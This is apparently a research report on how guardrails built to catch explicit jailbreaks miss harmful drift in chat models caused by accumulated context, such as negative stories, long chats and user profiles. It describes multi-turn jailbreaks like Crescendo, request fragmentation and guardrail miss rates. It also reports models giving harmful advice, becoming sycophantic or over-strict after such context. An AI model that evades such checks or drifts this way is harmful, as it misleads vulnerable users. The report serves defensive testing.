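# Why guardrails built to catch explicit malicious requests can miss harmful shifts caused by benign-looking context

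## What an input guardrail looks at, and what it is asked to find

A guardrail is software outside a language model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs, or both, and can flag or block them. Companies that build chatbots, tutors and customer-service agents often add one because a model's safety training does not stop every harmful answer. An input guardrail checks what people send to the model before the model replies. Much of the work on guardrails concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get help that the model was trained to refuse. But a model's behaviour can also get worse because of ordinary material that has built up in the conversation, and a guardrail built for jailbreaks may detect nothing wrong with that material.

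*Bad company corrupts good morals* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI counselling kiosk at a school. A pupil says that classmates mock him after school and asks what he should do. The model normally encourages him to talk to a teacher, a parent or someone else he trusts. After a long run of stories about bullying, betrayal and abandonment, it instead answers that "Most people only watch from a distance" and that it may be safer to stop expecting help. Nobody has requested anything that a filter would block. The scene is an illustration, but it is close to replies the researchers recorded in paired tests of the same request with and without the stories. They did not run a guardrail over the stories, so the claim that one would miss them is plausible but untested.

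### From text to verdict

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, describes a guardrail as a single function that takes content, such as a prompt or a reply, and returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's answer.

With OpenAI's moderation service, for example, a developer sends in text or an image, and a classifier, a model that only sorts content into categories, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 kinds of harm. A higher number means more confidence that the content belongs in that category. The service also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category and one for the content as a whole. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags only violence. The developer decides what to do with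 a flag. The sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a page for developers who connect the service to NVIDIA's own guardrail software, rejects content whose violence score exceeds 0.5. Developers can change this cut-off, which is called the threshold.

The list of categories is the guardrail's harm policy. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the categories for this one: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with seven narrower categories under them. None of them covers advice to stop looking for help. Self-harm is the closest, but it covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts such as suicide or cutting, and the kiosk's reply does none of that. A classifier that applied all 13 categories perfectly would therefore let the reply through.

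The simplest guardrails match the text against fixed rules, such as keyword lists or search patterns for phone numbers. These rules take almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why one fired, but as Wang and colleagues point out, an attack with new wording may not match any of them.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how classifiers are usually trained. People collect thousands of examples, label them safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so it has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, and it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

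A language model can take the policy as text. *Llama Guard* (2023) did this early on, with the harm categories and their descriptions written into the prompt. According to NVIDIA, which offers the model to developers, its successor Llama Guard 4 answers "safe" or "unsafe" and then lists the categories that the content violates. The gpt-oss-safeguard models go further and reason about whatever policy the developer supplies before giving a verdict, so a developer can easily add a category like "discourages the user from seeking help". However, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. Internally, the company runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the content they flag to a reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some of its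 launches.

The last two designs are becoming harder to tell apart. *GLiGuard* (2026) feeds category names and descriptions into a compact classifier, which its developers say is competitive with guard models 23 to 90 times its size.

Existing guard models mostly estimate the probability of a label *y*, such as "unsafe", given a text *x*, which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) writes as *p*(*y* | *x*). People can easily overlook what the product puts into *x* when they focus on the model that computes *p*.

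What a guardrail checks depends partly on where it is placed. An input guardrail runs before the model replies. Meta's instructions for Llama Guard 2, in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, require developers to leave out the model's response when checking the user's input. At the kiosk, an input guardrail would therefore not receive the sentence that does the harm, at least on the turn when the pupil hears it. An output guardrail checks the reply, often together with the prompt, so it has to wait until the model has finished. Many guardrails can check both inputs and replies, and a few read the model's internal activity while it runs, which requires access to the model itself.

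A guardrail can raise fewer false alarms if it waits for the model's reply. Wang and colleagues ran the same guard models before and after the reply on harmless prompts that look toxic. WildGuard, an open moderation model, wrongly flagged more than 10% of these prompts from the input alone and under 5% when it could also read the reply. Checking the input alone is faster, and blocking a prompt at that stage saves the computation needed to generate an answer.

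What a guardrail can detect partly depends on its unit of inspection, the stretch of text it judges at once. This may be a message, a turn (one user message and the model's reply), a conversation, or several conversations. Labels don't reliably show which unit a guardrail uses. Wang and colleagues define "session-level" guardrails as ones that consider the whole conversation history, but in their experiments they use the term for guardrails that read the model's input and output together, which need not include every earlier turn. Someone choosing a product should ask exactly which text it receives late in a conversation, such as on turn 30.

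### What input guardrails do well

The best input guardrails are now quite good at catching jailbreaks. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested their system on ten jailbreak strategies. From the input, it caught 93.1% of the attack prompts before the target model, ChatGLM3-6B, could answer, and it caught 90.9% and 92.0% with two other target models. On the ChatGLM3-6B attacks, Llama Guard 4 caught 67.6% from the input, Meta's small Prompt Guard classifier 53.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service 39.5%.

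The system first compares an incoming prompt with a store of known jailbreak prompts and computes a score from the three closest matches. If the prompt passes, the system then compares it with summaries of attack strategies that the system draws from research papers. This approach suits attacks that reuse a template. The full system, which also checks replies, caught every instance of AIM, a well-known prompt that tells the model to play a character without rules. It caught only about 76% of attacks by PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works.

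The system wrongly flagged only 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. But ChatGPT had generated those prompts as safe, legal instructions, with some role-play versions mixed in, so the test provides little evidence of how the system would treat someone telling it about a terrible week.

A pupil's account of being mocked doesn't resemble any known attack. Adding such accounts to the store of bad prompts wouldn't help, because nearly everyone who writes one needs the model to answer. The message is fine, but the model may respond badly to it because of everything else in its context.

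### Why earlier text changes the answer

A chat model does not answer the last message in isolation. On each turn it works from everything in its context: the developer's standing instructions, the earlier messages and replies, and any documents that the product has added. If *u* stands for a user message, *r* for a reply and *c* for the instructions and documents, the model draws its reply on turn *i* from

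*p*(*rᵢ* | *c*, *u₁*, *r₁*, …, *uᵢ₋₁*, *rᵢ₋₁*, *uᵢ*),

while a guardrail that inspects one message at a time computes *p*(*y* | *uᵢ*). Two conversations can end in the same message and get very different replies, and this guardrail will give both the same score.

People usually want this dependence on context, since a tutor that forgot the previous question would be useless. But a model that fits its reply to the surrounding text can also pick up a mood or assumptions from it. Yu and colleagues point to the framing effect, where a small change in the wording of the same ethical dilemma changes the model's decision. Stories convey much more than a change in wording does, because they imply who deserves trust, what usually happens to people who ask for help, and which behaviour is understandable under the circumstances. The reply has to fit with these implications even though none of them is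 an instruction.

In this report, contextual drift means a change in a model's behaviour caused by what has accumulated in its context, without an instruction to behave that way. When a user causes it on purpose, step by step, it is called steered drift. For example, Crescendo, a jailbreak method, opens with harmless questions and moves gradually towards a forbidden topic. Attacks spread over several turns are hard for input guardrails to catch. When Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard to screen inputs, it let through 56% of the 1,000 single-prompt jailbreaks they had sampled from real use, and 97% of 600 queries from ActorAttack, a multi-turn method.

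Unsteered drift is drift that nobody intended. For example, a lonely pupil returns to the same conversation every day and truthfully describes what happened, and the model's advice slowly turns bleak. Yu and colleagues frame their threat as an attacker who feeds such stories to a public kiosk, but the words could be identical in the two cases. Someone steering a model tends to leave traces, such as repeating a refused request in softer wording or gradually moving the topic in one direction. A distressed user may leave none of these, so a detector that looks for an attacker's habits is likely to miss the problem. The evidence has to come from the model's replies or from the conversation as a whole.

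### The gap, stated exactly

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a definition that someone can test against labelled conversations. Take a conversation *S* with turns *t₁* to *tₙ*, each made up of a message and a reply. Let *g*(*tᵢ*) be a risk score between 0 and 1 that a guardrail computes from turn *i* alone, and let *G*(*tᵢ* | *S₁…ᵢ₋₁*) be a score for the same turn that also takes the earlier turns into account. The conversation falls into the gap if it meets three conditions:

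1. The conversation as a whole violates the policy: *y*(*S*) = 1.
2. Every turn scores below the turn threshold *τ*: max *g*(*tᵢ*) < *τ*.
3. Some scorer that takes in the history reaches its own threshold *θ* at least once: max *G*(*tᵢ* | *S₁…ᵢ₋₁*) ≥ *θ*.

Besides drift, Mishra and colleagues include in the definition what they call fragmentation, where a user splits a forbidden procedure into innocent-looking questions and assembles the answers afterwards. The model may behave exactly the same on the last turn as on the first, and the harm comes from the combined answers.

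The definition's first condition also limits its coverage, because it requires the conversation to violate a policy. If no written policy forbids a counselling system from talking pupils out of seeking help, the kiosk conversation counts as harmless and the definition doesn't apply.

Read literally, the third condition is trivial, because a scorer that gives every turn a 1 would satisfy it. The condition is only meaningful if *G* must also not flag harmless conversations. With that requirement, the definition excludes drift that no scorer recognises. If a model became subtly worse and every available detector rated it as normal, the conversation would fall outside the gap even though a person was harmed. A low count of conversations in the gap may therefore mean that a system is safe, or that the scorer is weak.

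### Measuring a detector

Of the ten conversations below, four are harmful and six are harmless. Their scores are invented. Each conversation's turn score is its highest value of *g*, and its history score is its highest value of *G*. Both thresholds are 0.5.

| Conversation | Truth | Turn score | History score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.20 | 0.55 |
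| 4 | harmful | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 6 | harmless | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 9 | harmless | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 10 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Conversations 2 and 3 are in the gap. Conversation 4 is the awkward case from the previous paragraphs, a harmful conversation that neither scorer detects.

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful conversations that a detector flags. The turn scorer flags one of four, or 25%, and the history scorer flags three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that a detector flags. Both scorers flag only conversation 5 out of the six harmless ones, or about 17%. GuardrailAgent's 0.931 is a true-positive rate for single prompts, and its 1.6% is a false-positive rate.

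Both rates depend on the threshold. If the developer lowers the history threshold to 0.3, the scorer catches all four harmful conversations but also flags conversation 6, which doubles the false-positive rate to 33%. A true-positive rate means very little without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Four harmful and six harmless conversations make 24 pairs. The history scorer scores the harmful conversation higher in 21 of them, for an AUROC of 0.875, and the turn scorer does so in 17, for an AUROC of about 0.71. The turn scorer looks passable on this measure even though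 it misses three of the four harmful conversations at its threshold.

Detection lead measures timing, which none of these numbers captures. It is the number of turns from the alarm to the first harmful reply. If the history score for conversation 2 first reaches 0.5 on turn 5 and the first harmful reply comes on turn 7, the lead is two turns. If the alarm came on turn 9, after the pupil had read the advice, the lead would be minus two.

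## Testing whether stories alone change a model's advice

Before asking whether a guardrail misses a harmful shift, someone has to establish that the model shifts at all. The usual way to do this is a paired test, which puts the same question to the model with and without the context under study. Let *h*(*q*, *c*) be the chance that the model answers question *q* badly after context *c*. The effect of a set of stories on that question is then

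*h*(*q*, stories) − *h*(*q*, no stories),

and the tester averages this difference over many questions. Some questions are harder than others, but that doesn't bias the result, because the tester compares each question only with itself.

Yu and colleagues ran tests of this kind in a three-stage study called BreakingBad. Their results are a good reason to take drift caused by stories seriously. But they left out a control their argument needs, and anyone who copies the design should add it.

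### The BreakingBad experiments

The team assembled 300 negative stories. One hundred adapt real homicide cases, and the other 200 describe everyday wrongs, with 50 each on mistreatment of vulnerable people, invasions of privacy, violence or injury, and deception. The team gave stories to ten models from eight developers, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-7B, then had the models answer questions from Moral Scenarios, part of the widely used multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

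Each Moral Scenarios question describes two short scenes and asks whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in both, only the first, only the second, or neither, so guessing gets 25% right. One question pairs wearing a fake moustache to a costume party with watering a neighbour's lawn for money. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0.

In the second stage, the researchers looked at which questions the models now got wrong. In some runs they matched the topic of the stories to the questions, and in others they compared first-person with third-person versions. In the third stage, they replaced the exam questions with requests for advice in counselling, education, medicine, and law or finance, again with and without stories beforehand. They ran some of these conversations through a commercial "digital human", a talking avatar that cost them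 $245.

### What changed after the stories

After the homicide stories, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.4916, a loss of 10.8 percentage points, or 18% of its original score. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 0.5274 to 0.3870, a loss of 14.0 points, or 27%, which erased about half of its lead over guessing. The accuracy of Nemotron-49B, NVIDIA's version of Llama 3.3, hardly changed. The team reports an average loss of 12% to 31% but doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. A model that starts at 0.60 would fall to 0.53 after a 12% relative loss, but to 0.48 after a 12-point loss.

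Chance in the choice of questions can't easily explain drops this large. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* lists 895 questions. If the team used all of them, each accuracy has a standard error (the typical error from using a limited number of questions) of about 1.7 points, and GPT-4.1-mini's drop is more than four times the standard error of the difference.

Randomness in the model also probably doesn't explain the biggest drops. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, cites evidence that accuracy can vary by a few points between repeated runs at fixed settings, although a model at temperature 0 should give the same answer every time. Smaller changes are therefore hard to interpret. A few models gained slightly in some categories, and Yu and colleagues count these gains as signs of interference too. That makes their hypothesis hard to refute, since either a rise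 or a fall in accuracy supports it. Running the no-story condition twice would have shown how much scores vary between identical runs.

The everyday stories also lowered accuracy, and those about violence and privacy lowered it most on average. New errors were concentrated in questions that the team classed as morally ambiguous and in questions about vulnerable people. Accuracy fell less on questions about physical harm or plain dishonesty. The benchmark includes only scenes on which four out of five people agreed, so "ambiguous" must mean something milder here than usual. Stories about the neglect of vulnerable people lowered accuracy on questions about such people more than the homicide stories did. If this pattern is real, someone testing a school kiosk should use stories about bullying and lost friendships, since murder stories could understate the problem.

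### A less accurate model may be a stricter one

These drops reflect shifts in different directions. Yu and colleagues put Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 in a group that became over-defensive, condemning ordinary, harmless behaviour more often after the stories. GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more lenient and accepted mild misconduct that they had previously rejected. A third group, which includes Nemotron-49B, wavered in both directions.

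So Mistral-7B, which had the larger of the two drops, seems to have become too strict. In a counselling product, excessive strictness and excessive leniency are very different failures. An over-strict model might lecture a pupil who skipped football practice, while a lenient one might excuse a pupil who is taking other children's money. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, but a tester can easily separate them by counting how often the model condemns acceptable behaviour and how often it excuses wrongdoing.

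The question format could also explain some of the accuracy lost after a long run of stories. Earlier models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo did much better on the same scenes when they could judge each one separately, and most of the improvement came from replacing the lettered answer options with plain statements. After many stories, a model could therefore get worse at matching two verdicts to the right letter without any change in its moral judgement.

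The third stage, in which the model gives advice, is closer to what a product does. Asked about dividing property in a divorce, a model without the stories recommended a fair division under the law. After stories about hidden assets and failed courts, it replied that "Fair division exists mostly on paper" and suggested trusts and indirect ways of isolating assets. In education, the advice moved from improving one's grades to understanding "hidden networks". Yu and colleagues report that medical replies focused more on the institution's limits and less on the patient, though they give no example.

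These replies show that a shift can happen, but not how often, because the paper gives no scoring rubric, no raters, and no count of how many replies changed. Readers have to trust Yu and colleagues that the printed examples are representative and that the talking avatar made the drift worse, a claim for which the paper gives no numbers. If the model behind the avatar receives only text, the avatar's face and voice can't affect it. Any difference would have to come from something else that the platform changes, such as its standing instructions or the way it stores the conversation.

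The paper's lists of models don't fully agree either. The list of ten tested models contains no Qwen model, yet the groups described above include Qwen-14B and Qwen-32B. They also include Claude Sonnet 4, which may be the model that the first list calls only "Anthropic Claude". The paper also labels GPT-4.1-mini inconsistently, as one of the more strictly aligned models in the setup but as moderately aligned in the results. In the second stage, "alignment" means accuracy on Moral Scenarios before the stories, so the finding about moderately aligned models shows only that models with middling scores on this benchmark lost the most accuracy. Models with low scores had less room to fall before reaching chance accuracy.

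### Would any long text have done the same?

In the main experiment, the condition with negative stories also includes a lot more text than the condition without them. Yu and colleagues never gave the models neutral text of the same length, and they don't report how long the stories were. Their test therefore measures the combined effect of negative content and length.

Length is a reasonable concern. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested Llama-3-8B and a version of Mistral-7B, which closely match two of the models in BreakingBad, on several tasks padded with blank space. With 30,000 tokens of padding (a token is a word or part of a word), performance fell by at least 7% on every task, and by 48% on one.

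Blank space is a poor substitute for ordinary text, however. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MMLU questions. It got 59.1% right with no filler, 57.5% when neutral text brought the context to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% when blank space did. A tester who used blank space as the control would attribute a 23-point drop to length, even though neutral text lowered accuracy by less than two points. Liu's results suggest that length alone may explain little of the BreakingBad result, but they come from one small model, and Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens.

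*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) did include neutral stories in a test of moral choices. Its stories are mild. A negative one might describe a foul smell, and a neutral one might describe getting ready for work. In scenarios with a clearly right option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, negative stories made Llama-3.2-3B almost 30 percentage points less likely to choose that option than with no story. But negative stories lowered this probability by at most about 9 points in any model when compared with neutral stories. So at least two-thirds of Llama's drop would have happened with a neutral story too.

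That result doesn't justify cutting the BreakingBad figures by two-thirds. In another of Shaw and colleagues' experiments, models judged how other people had behaved, and the control made the measured effect larger. Negative stories made Gemma-3-4B 48 points more likely to answer "wrong" than no story did, and 53 points more likely than neutral stories did, because the neutral stories had made the model slightly more forgiving. The size and even the direction of the correction depend on the model and the task, so the tester has to run the control.

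Yu and colleagues report that first-person stories caused up to 18% more degradation than third-person versions, and they suggest that the model becomes immersed in the narrator's values. That may be right, but the exam questions also ask the model to judge what "I" did. After dozens of stories in which another "I" describes committing crimes, the model might mix up the narrators. The first-person result needs its own control to distinguish these explanations.

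Liu's main experiment makes confusion a plausible explanation. The models had to recall a code attached to a word, such as "river", from a long context. Statements that gave other words other codes had little effect on recall, while a single statement that gave "river" a different code greatly reduced it. A second "I" could interfere with the first in a similar way. Giving the narrator of the scenes in the questions a name could test this. If the first-person effect then disappears, confusion is the better explanation.

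Other evidence suggests that point of view matters even without long immersion. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Changing a dilemma's point of view but not its content flipped 24.3% of the models' verdicts. Superficial edits flipped 7.5%, which is within the range of 4% to 13% of verdicts that changed when the models were asked again.

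### The missing guardrail

Yu and colleagues conclude that defences built for jailbreaks largely fail to catch this kind of drift, but they did not run a guardrail, so they have evidence only that the drift occurs.

The claim that guardrails can miss these shifts is weakest for the best-documented numbers. GPT-4.1-mini's drop from 0.60 to 0.4916 followed a hundred first-person accounts of extreme violence, which a moderation classifier with a violence category could well flag. The everyday stories about privacy and deception support the claim better, as do the counselling stories about pupils whom nobody helped, because a guardrail is less likely to flag them. A tester who wants to show that a guardrail has this gap would do better to start with those stories.

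The team also proposes ways to prevent drift but reports no tests of them. One is to insert regular reminders about empathy, fairness and the user's wellbeing. Another is to limit how much emotional material builds up by giving older text less weight, splitting the model's memory into segments or resetting the context. A third is to monitor the model's written reasoning, because it often became cynical before the replies became harmful.

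Shaw and colleagues told models to ignore morally irrelevant context, but this didn't reliably help, and it made the context's effect larger in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. A reminder about empathy is a different instruction and might work better, but that isn't safe to assume. The same team also read Qwen3-4B's reasoning and found that it explicitly used an irrelevant story about a messy roommate to predict what the user would do. This supports monitoring the reasoning, at least for models that write it out.

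### Controls that work

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a better design to copy. It tests whether a user's distress makes models more willing to endorse a rash decision. In one scenario, an office worker who has 500 followers and earns about $75 a month from essays wants to quit and write full time. One version of the conversation gives all the facts in a single message. A second spreads them over several turns without emotion. A third keeps the same facts and number of turns as the second but adds burnout and desperation.

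Shin and colleagues ran six commercial models through three scenarios in each version, six times each, for 324 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it encouraged the decision, and was not told which version the reply came from. The averages were 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the neutral conversation and 31.5 for the distressed one. The distressed conversation therefore scored 19.3 points above the single message, but the neutral version showed that only 12.9 of those points could be attributed to emotion. The other 6.4 might come from the longer conversation or from chance (*p* = 0.083). When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same replies, the effect of emotion was 13.9 points, so a bias in Gemini's scoring is unlikely to explain it.

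Five of the six models shifted, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than most of the models in BreakingBad. Claude Opus 4.8 did not shift significantly. A model's price didn't predict the result, so a team has to test the model it uses.

Their scoring mixes tone with advice, which a tester should avoid. "Supportive tone" is one of the eight items in the score, and a change from the lowest to the highest mark on one item adds 12.5 points to the total, almost the whole average effect. A model that gave a distressed user the same warning in kinder words would therefore seem to have given worse advice. The score also includes items for risk warnings and caution, so tone probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but scoring the advice separately would show whether it does.

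Two of the team's checks are worth copying. First, two people rated a sample of 72 items without knowing the condition or the model. They broadly agreed with the automated judge about which replies were more encouraging, but their scores were about 24 points higher, so differences between conditions are more trustworthy than absolute scores. Second, the team found that technical limits had cut off or emptied some replies, which made the two most expensive of the models that later proved vulnerable look robust. Testers should therefore read the raw replies before concluding that a model is safe.

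In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 first-person accounts of trauma, each about 300 words long, followed by an anxiety questionnaire designed for people. The model's average score rose from 30.8 to 67.8 on a scale from 20 to 80. A control passage of the same length, about two-chamber legislatures, produced lower scores than any of the trauma stories.

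The comparison rules out length as the explanation. But because the passage about legislatures has no narrator, characters or plot, the comparison can't show whether trauma matters or whether any personal story would raise the score. The questionnaire also doesn't measure advice, since a model may score higher for anxiety and still tell a pupil to talk to a teacher.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) solves much of this problem with 192 short emotional stories, each paired with a neutral version that keeps the characters, setting and approximate length. In one story, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the father reads the fund's statement and finds that the balance has grown. The two versions are 82 and 81 words long. Rage, terror, grief and loathing account for 96 of the pairs, or roughly 7,900 words of negative text if the example's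 length is typical. The stories are in the third person, so a tester would need to write first-person versions.

### A corrected test, worked through

Suppose a school wants to test its counselling kiosk. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The tester writes 40 requests that pupils might plausibly make. Before running anything, the tester defines a harmful reply as one that discourages the pupil from seeking help, and gives tone a separate score. For each request, the tester then draws 30 negative stories at random and prepares four conditions:

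1. no added context;
2. the neutral twins of the 30 stories, in the third person;
3. the negative stories in the third person;
4. the same negative stories in the first person.

The tester draws new stories for each request, because a test with one fixed block would mostly measure the effect of that block. The model answers each request five times in each condition, at the product's temperature, for a total of 800 replies. Two raters see each request with its reply, in random order and without the context. The tester also sends the guardrail the same text it would receive in the product, and records the guardrail's score and verdict. The same design works for documents, example dialogues or long chats in place of stories.

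| Condition | Harmful replies (of 200) | Conversations flagged (of 40) | Harmful replies in unflagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 8 (4%) | 0 | 8 |
| Neutral stories | 14 (7%) | 1 | 14 |
| Negative, third person | 30 (15%) | 2 | 29 |
| Negative, first person | 48 (24%) | 3 | 44 |

A test with only the first and last conditions would show an effect of 20 points. Neutral stories account for 3 of those points, making the stories negative adds 8, and changing the narrator from the third person to "I" adds another 9. If the school can run a fifth condition, it should use neutral stories in the first person to check whether the 9 points depend on the stories being negative.

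The tester still has to rule out chance. The five replies to one request will tend to resemble each other, so treating 200 replies as 200 independent observations would make the result look more certain than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a drift test that handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions. The simplest solution here is to reduce each request to one number: its share of harmful replies after negative stories minus its share after neutral ones. With *n* requests, and a standard deviation *s* among these differences, the standard error of their average is

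SE = *s* / √*n*.

If the differences for the first-person stories have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√40, or 4.7 points. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is about 8 to 26 points, so the first-person stories almost certainly do harm. If the standard deviation for the third-person stories is 28 points, the interval is about −1 to 17 points, so the 8-point effect could be due to chance.

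A larger test could resolve it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size *d*, the tester needs about (2.8 × *s*/*d*)² requests. For an 8-point effect that is (2.8 × 28/8)², or 96 requests. Adding requests usually helps more than adding replies to the same 40, because extra replies only reduce the randomness within each request. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general, because subtracting one result from the other removes the variation that the same question tends to produce under both conditions.

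If the interval includes zero, the school can't yet conclude that the model is stable. It should decide beforehand how much drift it would tolerate, say 5 points, and call the model stable only if the whole interval lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes such equivalence tests, as well as a null test that compares two samples from the same model. For the kiosk's null test, the school would run the no-context condition twice. If the two runs differ by 6 points, something is wrong with the sampling or the rating, and the school should place little trust in the 8-point effect.

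The last two columns of the table show how often the guardrail missed harmful replies, which BreakingBad does not measure. After first-person stories, the model gave 48 harmful replies, and only 4 of them came in conversations that the guardrail had flagged, a true-positive rate of 8%. The guardrail flagged 3 of the 40 conversations in that condition, or 7.5%, so flagging the same number at random would have worked about as well.

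Before concluding that the guardrail is at fault, the tester should send a few well-known jailbreaks through the same route. If the guardrail doesn't flag those either, it may be switched off, or the product may not be sending it the text.

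## Testing the effect of long chats, reading and examples

Researchers have also run paired tests on debates, long reading, stored user profiles, real chat histories and lists of example answers. All of these can change what a model says, but how much depends heavily on the model and the material.

### Arguing with a model, and just giving it something to read

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. Two of the tasks were deliberate attempts to change the model's answer, either through a debate with another model or through ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which are requests that one model in the pair accepted and the other refused.

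In the other two tasks, the model either read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched the same subjects on the web, without anyone arguing with it. It then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control and abortion.

The team also measured actions. For example, a model might say it supports veganism and then have to choose a restaurant. The table shows the percentage of stated answers that changed, then the percentage of actions that did. The persuasion column covers the version in which the persuader supplied facts.

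| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
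| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Persuasion seems to have a much larger effect than reading, but the comparison is imperfect because the two halves of the study use different questions. The team also chose the safety queries because the models disagreed about them, so each model faced an opponent with a different view.

A changed answer also isn't necessarily worse. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the safety queries and then tended to persuade its partner that the request might be harmful. Some of GPT-5's 54.7% shift may therefore reflect greater caution.

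The main results also lack a baseline for how often a model's responses change when it is asked the same thing twice. GPT-5's stated answers changed only 1.7% of the time after web research, so random variation probably explains little of the 13.5% after reading. But its actions changed about 10% of the time after either task, even though reading changed its stated answers far more than research did. Much of that 10% could be noise in GPT-5's choices or in the judgments of GPT-5-mini, which assessed what stance each action implied.

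Under persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated answers within the first few rounds, while their actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. So a tester who only asks a school's counselling kiosk for its opinion may stop too early. If the kiosk can alert staff, the test should also check whether it still does so late in a conversation.

Web research had less effect than reading. Geng and colleagues point out that the research agents kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents, which may explain the difference. A product that pastes full documents into the context may therefore be more exposed than one that summarises them first.

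The team also tested which part of a text causes the shift. When they blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question, Grok 4 shifted about as often as before. They conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also shifted in 76.7% of cases when it was given only the ten most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, compared with 90% for the full texts. With about 30 cases per condition, that is a difference of only four cases. Either part of the text seems to be enough to shift Grok 4, so removing a few sentences would probably not prevent drift.

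### Long chats and stored profiles

Much of the newer work studies sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user when it should correct or disagree with them. This work also controls for length, which the narrative study did not.

For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages that invite a model to agree with something doubtful and sent them to 14 models, with and without extra context. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Another person's profile made little difference. A 32,000-token conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points, while conversations of that length containing personal material raised it by about 2 points, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

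The profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Its effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. With the technical conversation in between, it added 3.87 points instead of 6.97.

These profiles describe invented people. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of real chats from 38 students, averaging about 34,000 tokens per student. They then asked models about ten everyday conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was at fault.

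The students' full chat histories raised sycophancy by 12 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 points in Claude Sonnet 4. Short profiles distilled from the same chats raised it by 45 and 33 points. GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either. Part of the profile effect may come from the prompt that delivered the profiles, which told the model to personalise its answers.

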